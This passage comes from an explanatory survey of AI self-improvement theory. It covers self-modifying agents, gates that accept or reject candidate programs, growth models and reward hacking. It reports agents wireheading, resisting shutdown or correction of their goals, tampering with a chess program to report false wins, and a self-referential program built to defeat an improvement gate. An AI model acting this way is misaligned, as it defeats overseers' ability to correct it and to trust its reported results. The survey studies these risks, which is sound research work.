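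This result is limited, as Demski and colleagues admit, because an agent that settles everything at the start has no later decisions to trust. Their next theorem covers an agent that decides one situation at a time, where a familiar coordination problem can undermine trust. They imagine an agent that has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. The theorem has to assume that such cases don't arise, which comes close to assuming the trust it was meant to explain.

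### Three ways to value a changed future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that calculate perfectly rather than relying on proofs. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

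One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets rewards for making legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but predicts its own actions as if self-modification would not change its policy. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that the modified policy will choose its later actions.

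As an invented example, let γ be 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. Good chess earns 0.6 per step on average, and random moves earn 0.1. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer one move to another, so we assume it plays at random.

| Agent | Value it assigns to keeping its goal | Value it assigns to using the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
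| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for it in any environment, since no other choice can yield more than a utility of 1 at every step. The agent may then play chess arbitrarily badly. In the worst case, its only goal is to keep running with its new utility function, and people might find it hard to stop the agent.

The ignorant agent is indifferent. It has no wish to change its goal, but it doesn't see what the command would do to its later moves, so it may use it by accident. (Everitt and colleagues count physical damage as self-modification too, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and breaking its own computer.)

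The realistic agent declines because it expects that accepting would lead to one more good move followed by random play, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 by its current utility function. Under the general theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then in every situation the agent actually reaches, its current policy does exactly as well by the original utility function as the first policy would have done.

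The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's current policy is still optimal under the original utility function. If the agent chose a successor that would act worse after some possible observation, its expected utility would be lower than if it had chosen the original policy, so its choice would not have been optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but no rewrite it chooses will lower its expected utility under the original function.

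Omohundro's argument for goal preservation is therefore correct for agents that foresee the effects of a change and judge them by their current goal, but it fails for the other two kinds of agent. The theorem assumes that realistic agents judge the future by their current goal, so it doesn't refute Ward, Semler and their co-author, who deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goal.

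The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The agent optimises perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do. Neither its utility function nor its observations depend directly on the modifications. The agent can also make any modification at any time, but this assumption is harmless, since an agent that would refrain from modifying itself with unlimited opportunity would also refrain with less. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues treat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as following one fixed policy, because the same rule always determines how experience changes its behaviour. So little follows from the theorem about agents that developers retrain from outside.

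An agent that keeps its goal can still be unsafe. If the designers gave the realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct that function. The chess agent might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. This would be reward hacking, even though the agent's goal of receiving high rewards had not changed.

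### When the agent is only nearly rational

No real system optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model of Everitt and colleagues but allows the agent small errors. It considers ε-optimisers, which are agents whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best they could achieve.

An example shows how this can go wrong. Let γ be 0.9 again and ε be 0.1, so the agent is within 1% of the maximum of 10. At each step it can do something useful, worth 1, or something useless, worth 0. It considers a plan in which it does useful things for 44 steps, handing over at each step to a successor that continues the plan, and then does only useless things.

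Under this plan, the agent gives up everything from step 45 onwards, a loss of 10. But at step 1 it discounts that loss by a factor of 0.9 for each of the 44 steps until then, which leaves 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 0.1. That is within the agent's tolerance, so it may adopt the plan.

As the useless period gets closer, the same loss grows by about 11% per step:

| Current step | Future loss under the plan, measured from that step | Largest expected loss the theorem allows |
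|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.29 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.56 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that has to stay within 0.1 of the best available choice at every step would abandon the plan well before step 45. The self-modifying agent has to meet that standard only for its first choice, and by step 45 it has become a successor that no longer meets it.

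The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. If the policy at step t loses δ, measured from step t, then the first agent counts this as γ^(t−1) × δ. It tolerates a total loss of ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), although it can't exceed the maximum possible utility. The expected loss at step t is therefore at most

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

Tětek and colleagues show that agents can come within a factor of γ of this bound, so the exponential growth can actually occur and is not just an artifact of the proof. The growth is faster when the agent is less patient. With γ at 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, the plan would need 459 useful steps, instead of 44, to become acceptable.

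The agent never gives up more than ε of discounted value, so nothing has gone wrong by its own standard. The outcome is still a problem for designers who care about step 45 as much as step 1 and added the discount factor only to make planning easier.

By contrast, self-modification does not magnify the errors of a perfect optimiser with limited knowledge. Tětek and colleagues consider such agents with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or a discount factor that makes them too impatient. A perfect optimiser never chooses a successor that does worse by its own standards, so the successor inherits the original error without adding to it.

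For example, if the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, whether we measure at step 1 or step 1,000. A constant limit isn't always small, and it rises to about 1.65 if the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are instead off by up to 0.01 at each step.

These are worst cases. An imperfect optimiser might make scattered mistakes instead of concentrating all its error in the distant future. The model also leaves out developers, who could notice at step 30 that things were getting worse and restore an earlier version. But it does show that Everitt and colleagues' guarantee is fragile, because an agent that starts within 1% of perfect rationality can end up worthless by its original goal.

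### The program that is good only if the gate rejects it

In the models so far, the agent chooses which changes to make to itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automatic gate could make that choice correctly every time. They treat agents as computer programs. The gate is also a program, which takes the current agent p and a candidate replacement q and always halts, either accepting or rejecting q. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

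They prove that no gate can be both, even for a very simple true objective J. Under J, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

Let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q does the following:

```
run the gate on the pair (p, q)
if the gate accepts q:  output 0
if the gate rejects q:  output 1
```

It may seem suspicious that q refers to its own code before anyone has finished writing it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the theory of computation, guarantees that such programs exist. (A program that prints its own text is a familiar example of the same trick.) There are now two cases:

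- The gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and q is no better than p. The gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement, so it is not sound.
- The gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and q is better than p. The gate has rejected a genuine improvement, so it is not complete.

The gate always halts, so one of these must happen. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

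Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always determine whether another program's behaviour has a given property if some programs have that property and others don't. Once we fix the incumbent, "better than the incumbent" is such a property. Their proof adds an explicit example of a program that exploits the gate by using the gate's own verdict.

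Schmidhuber had already considered Rice's theorem as an objection to the Gödel machine. He replied that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This is a fair point, and Moser and colleagues later recover some guarantees in a similar way.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues show that a task easier than judging every candidate is also impossible. In this task, a searcher reads the code of a program that generates candidates and must return one improvement if the program generates any. Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover it.

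The argument uses a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all copies of the incumbent p. The program q runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher returns q, q is worthless. If it returns anything else, q is the only improvement on the list and the searcher has missed it, either by reporting that there is none or by returning a copy of p.

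Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and reaches the right verdict on each pair of programs with probability at least 2/3. It always halts, so on any given pair it has only finitely many possible sequences of coin tosses. An ordinary program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that was at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which the first theorem rules out.

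Developers could also hide the gate's code. A proposer that can't see the code can't write q directly, although it may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. Hiding the code may keep a particular proposer from finding q, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because q still exists. A person is not a program that always halts, so the theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults one, though the person could still judge incorrectly.

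Giving up one of the two requirements makes the other easy. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. The Gödel machine also gives up completeness for soundness, but it is more useful than a gate that rejects everything because it accepts changes proven to be improvements. To prove that q beats p, one has to show that p never outputs 1. If p runs forever, that may be true but unprovable from the gate's axioms. Moser and colleagues show that every gate that requires such a proof misses infinitely many improvements.

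These proofs don't show how often an ordinary loop goes wrong. They construct one bad candidate for each gate, and an ordinary coding agent may never propose anything like it. Self-reference isn't needed to explain the bad updates that Gao and colleagues counted. Their more cautious gate doesn't conflict with the result of Moser and colleagues, which rules out a stronger guarantee, one that would hold for every possible pair of programs.

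### What time limits restore, and what they hide

Because real tests have time limits, Moser and colleagues define a bounded score that counts an answer only if the program gives it within T steps. They also limit the number of candidates and the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first that beats the incumbent on the bounded score. It never returns a program that is worse by that score, and it always finds an improvement if the candidates include one.

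The earlier trick now fails because q has to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher runs candidates for up to T steps each, so it needs more than T steps in total. As a result, q runs out of time before it can output anything and scores 0.

But the searcher's guarantee applies only to a proxy for J, the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each make the agent worse, but that a perfect gate for the bounded score would accept. The following version has ten tasks and five updates. The true score counts all the tasks the agent eventually gets right, and the bounded score counts only those it gets right within the time limit.

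| Update | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate registers the faster answer, but the broken task had never finished in time, so breaking it doesn't lower the score. No candidate runs the gate or tries to deceive it, and luck plays no part because the gate measures the bounded score exactly. A held-out evaluation with the same time limit would also miss the decline, because slow answers would earn no score on the new tasks either.

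The example assumes that a slow correct answer is worth as much as a fast one. That's often close to true for an agent that spends a night looking for a bug in a program, but it may be false for a chatbot.

A longer time limit would expose the problem, because the starting agent would score 10 and the final one 5. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-running the evaluation with a much longer one. They do not establish how far the true score could fall between these checks if the proposer learned when to expect them.

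## Models of when gains compound and when they level off

Even a gate that never made a mistake would not determine how much each accepted change adds. In the T-round model, every upgrade raises output by 10%, no matter how many came before it. In practice, one improvement can make the next easier or harder to find.

### Three series and an equation

Suppose the first round of a loop adds 10 units of capability. If each later gain is half the one before, the total approaches 20 but never passes it. If every gain is 10, growth is linear and ten rounds give 100. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, ten rounds give about 260, and the tenth alone adds more than 50.

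Total capability can grow without limit even if each round adds less than the one before. If round n adds 10/n units (10, then 5, then 3.3), the total is about 29 after ten rounds and 75 after a thousand, but it eventually passes any given number.

For continuous growth, the simplest model is

dC/dt = k × C^r.

C is capability, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly current capability affects the rate of progress. If C is 1% higher, progress is about r% faster. The table starts from C = 1 and uses k = 0.1 per month.

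| r | After 5 months | After 10 months | After 15 months | After 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | 400 |

With r between 0 and 1, capability rises by more each month, but the percentage growth rate falls. At r = 1 the growth rate is constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the growth rate itself rises, and capability in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date (month 20 in the last row). Real capability can't become infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must slow growth before then.

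After five months, the highest row is less than 20% above the lowest, so it is hard to estimate r from early data. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. The exponential row, for example, would become a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of C. Benchmark scores have no natural scale, so a curve of scores that bends upwards doesn't by itself show that r is above 1.

### Harder problems against better researchers

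In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that an intelligence explosion requires increases in intelligence to bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led only to a 5% gain, that to a 2.5% gain, and so on, the gains would level off at a total of about 21%.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that whether gains compound depends on the returns a system gets from reinvesting cognitive work in its own cognition. He saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns in human evolution, because our ancestors kept gaining abilities without needing ever more natural selection. But natural selection did not become more effective at improving brains as brains improved. His evidence therefore concerns how hard the improvements were to find, and not how much each one would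 help a system find the next.

Evidence from industry suggests the opposite. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues conclude from this work that r is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They cite similar results for software and AI algorithms, excluding any help from AI itself.

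Help from AI could change whether gains compound or level off. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Past progress affects new progress directly, usually by using up the easy ideas, and indirectly, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The value of r for algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two effects. If the direct effect contributes 0.4, for example, the indirect effect has to contribute more than 0.6 for growth to speed up without extra people or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

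The mathematician Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same balance as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, computing limits and integration into the next system. The hardening rate σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise productivity by 6%, half of that benefit remains, and further progress becomes 4% harder, then R = (0.06 × 0.5) / 0.04 = 0.75. When research is fast compared with the time it takes to build a successor, a lead of 10 units gained by chance shrinks to about 7.5 after one development cycle and 5.6 after two. With R = 1.2, it grows to 12 and then 14.4.

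Progress can therefore be fast without compounding. In Burtsev's basic model, extra researchers make discoveries faster but also use up the easy ones faster, which leaves R unchanged. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed of compounding. With R = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a lead takes at least 23 months to double, however quickly the research goes.

Compounding can also stop. Burtsev considers a research field where capability x has a limit of 1 and σ = 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and is 0.75 at the halfway point. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit. Companies that learn from one another could also compound together even if none could do so alone. For example, two companies, each with an internal R of 0.7 and a further 0.4 from the other's work, have a joint R of 1.1.

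### What a fixed task adds

No value of r gives a ceiling. Even at r = −1, where every gain makes the next one slower, capability grows like a square root and eventually passes any level. But a fixed task can impose a ceiling. The coding agent in the earlier invented example can't repair more than 100% of its programs, so a visible score of 84 leaves it 16 points to gain. It might still become more able after reaching 100, but the gate couldn't select for that. A chess program that plays itself can go further, because its opponent improves along with it.

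Many engineering tasks have limits of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level code that runs a network's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

An agent may also stop improving well before it reaches the task's limit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but only from the lower branches. If the robot can reach 60% of the apples, it leaves 40% on the tree when working alone, or 20% if people have already picked half the apples at every height. Running it for longer or adding an identical robot doesn't get any more apples picked. A taller robot, meaning a stronger model, brings another one-time jump.

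Cunningham and Shetty's test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe applied standard programming techniques and saved around 1% each.

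The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% speedup, though METR called the figure very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already well-optimised version. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

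This fits the apple-picking model, but it is a hard test for agents because other contributors had already found so many improvements. Cunningham and Shetty also allow for compounding in AI research. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the length of task an agent can handle leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many easy improvements are left, which nobody has counted.

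### When a model judges its own answers

The limit is stricter if a model learns only from its own judgement. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the principle that a model can't create information by training on its own output, though it may contain knowledge it rarely uses. They define sharpening as any process that makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates most highly. In their main analysis, a model's rating of an answer is the probability that it would give that answer.

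In an invented example, a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most likely answer is correct, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong, and it gives the correct answer 10% of the time. Its expected score is 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1 = 34. After perfect sharpening, it always gives its most likely answer, so it scores 60. Sharpening can't raise the score further, and the model no longer gets any of the other 40 questions right.

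Such a gain is possible because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. A model can quickly calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer among all possible texts can take an impractical amount of computing. One remedy is to sample N answers, keep the one with the highest rating, and train the model to produce it directly.

The number of samples needed depends on how often the preferred answer appears. An answer with a probability of 1 in 20 takes 20 samples on average to find, and one with a probability of 1 in a million takes a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and rates answers needs a number of samples that grows with this average. They also show that a method that explores deliberately can avoid this growth when the set of possible models has a helpful mathematical structure. The answer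 it finds is still the one the original model rates highest.

In their experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. The gains usually levelled off at around 10 or 20 samples. In some cases more samples made the results worse, partly because shorter answers have higher probabilities and leave out useful working. Training the small model Phi3.5-Mini on the selected answers raised its accuracy by about 19% on competition mathematics but only about 2% on school arithmetic, relative to its usual way of answering.

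With 50 attempts, nearly every model produced at least one correct answer to most questions, which suggests that a better judge could select more correct answers. But some tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 random guesses would almost always include the right answer.

### How the gap between solving and checking closes

Researchers call a model's advantage in judging answers over producing them the generation-verification gap or the solver-verifier gap. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how it changes during training. They measure the solver by the model's uncertainty about a single answer, and the verifier by its uncertainty about the best answer it selects from several. Lower is better. Their equations are

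dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE,

where U_s and U_v are the two uncertainties, α and β set how fast each one falls, and E is larger when the gap between them is larger.

Suppose U_s starts at 10 and U_v at 6, and training has no effect once the gap between them reaches zero. If judging doesn't improve at all (β = 0), U_s finishes at 6. If judging improves half as fast as solving, both finish at 2. In either case the gap closes exponentially, so each round's gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in the series that never passes 20.

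The model assumes that solving improves faster than judging (α > β), which guarantees that the gains level off. If judging improved as fast as solving, the gap between them would stay open and the equations would have no such limit. The evidence that the gap closes comes from small language models over ten rounds of training, where exponential curves fitted the measurements well. Phi-4-mini rose from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% on school arithmetic. These scores are for the training problems, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to new ones.

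Sun and colleagues also tried adding answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised the average score on competition mathematics by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On school arithmetic, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini's score and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.8 points. Outside answers seem to help mainly when they are clearly better than the model's own judgement.

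More recent work suggests that not every model has a usable gap. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the advantage in judging varies with the problem and the model, and that models tend to favour their own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that taught itself to improve on logic puzzles with two or three characters. Without an answer key, it struggled to teach itself versions with six to eight. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of their own feedback, but other researchers have reported self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion, so there may be no general size threshold.

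An external checker, such as a test suite, can raise the limit because its results contain information that the model lacked. The model still has to produce a correct answer occasionally for the checker to accept. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a perfect checker alone won't make the search practical.

### Estimating the present strength of the feedback

Whether AI research as a whole is compounding depends on quantities that outsiders can only partly observe. To estimate them, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition r > 1 as a product of three factors:

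return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The model assumes that efficiency and inputs both grow roughly threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. It measures the effect of algorithms on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and the model assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

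They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

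Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because it needs computing power as well as labour. But Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, and an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise.

The threshold is less secure than the comparison suggests. Estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper cites run from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the largest models, partly because they cover different stages of training. Keeping everything else the same, they imply very different thresholds:

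| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, the 9% estimate is above the threshold. If the true gain were twofold instead of fourfold, the estimate would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every row. Research inputs may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again. So the calculation makes a self-sustaining acceleration look unlikely for the period it covers but does not rule one out.

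Two of the paper's authors say much the same in a note for METR (2026), where they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear how much AI is speeding up AI research. AI developers do not systematically report how much of the work they have automated or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

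Even a real acceleration might be limited to some capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help to optimise algorithms from the broader ones that matter for the economy. Gains in optimising algorithms could compound while the broader capabilities advance slowly, especially if useful work in other fields needs data that better algorithms can't replace. But narrow progress could also spread, for example if a system trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

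### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing uses computing power. Suppose a project takes one week of thinking and one week of running experiments. An AI that did the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed. After that, smarter researchers could help only by choosing better or smaller experiments.

The need for experiments appears to be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. They also cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements worked best in large training runs. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is

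C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect. Power supplies, local opposition to data centres, or a shortage of money could hold T down.

The counterargument is that researchers can adapt. They may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year, so the past pattern may not apply to an AI that has to improve on fixed hardware. Such an AI would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Running models more efficiently would also let more AIs do research on the same chips. And if better AI earns its developers more money, they can buy more chips, although this feedback is slower than feedback through software alone.

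Whether gains compound or level off depends largely on how easily research labour can replace experiments, and attempts to estimate this from past data have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure the results. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

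## How stronger optimisation separates the score from the goal

The growth models treat a rising score as rising capability. In the invented coding example, that stopped being true once the agent began returning the answers the tests expected. Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, but the problem arises wherever people reward a number. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

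### Why a search for high scores finds errors

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so keeping the highest-scoring answers selects for both quality and overrating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overrating to compression. A score reduces many requirements to one number, so very different answers can earn the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the last line can't distinguish a valid proof from an invented one, and the invented one is often easier to write.

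In an invented example, a model writes answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 10 points to any answer containing a certain phrase. One answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, regardless of quality. We sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, and we strengthen the search by sampling more.

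| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

With 100 samples, there is only about a 10% chance that any answer contains the phrase, so the winner is usually the best answer. With 3,000 samples the chance is 95%, and the winner is the best of the few answers with the phrase. The scorer is no worse than before, but the search is now hard enough to find its one mistake nearly every time. True quality recovers at the bottom of the table because about 100 answers now contain the phrase and the scorer can still tell which of those is best. (Without the bug, 100,000 samples would have given a true quality of about 4.4.)

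### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked which pairs of reward functions allow this kind of failure. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a loss by the true reward. This is narrower than reward hacking as defined earlier, which need not lower the true reward.

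The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either room it rewards.

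That safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also clean a room some of the time. Under policy A, it always cleans the attic and nothing else. Under policy B, it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy value is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, while the value to the owner is 1 for A and 1.9 for B. Switching from B to A raises the proxy value by 0.1 and lowers the value to the owner by 0.9.

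Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this is almost always possible when the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward depends linearly on how often the agent does each thing, so a policy can lose a little on what the proxy counts and gain a lot on what it leaves out. Considering only policies that are already close to optimal doesn't remove the problem.

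If the agent can choose from only a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. This applies to a self-improvement loop that tests 50 candidates. But developers can't use the theorem to determine whether the proxy they have is unhackable.

The definition is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It covers any pair of policies, even ones the agent is unlikely to find. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if it gives no credit for solving climate change, though nobody expects the robot to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. Researchers therefore had to measure how much damage optimisation does in practice.

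### The curves of 2022

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its experiments were on GPT-3 models, which are long out of date, but later researchers still use its set-up and formulas.

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model against its predictions. Measuring the true objective would require asking people repeatedly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores defined what counted as good. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score at each stage.

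They measured optimisation pressure by how far the optimised model had moved from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives only one of them, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, they defined the distance as d = √KL.

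They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which keeps the answer that the proxy rates highest out of n samples and gives KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, set to zero for the starting model, followed a different curve in each case:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors drag it down. Both depend on the proxy, and each method has its own values. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

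| Distance d | Samples n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

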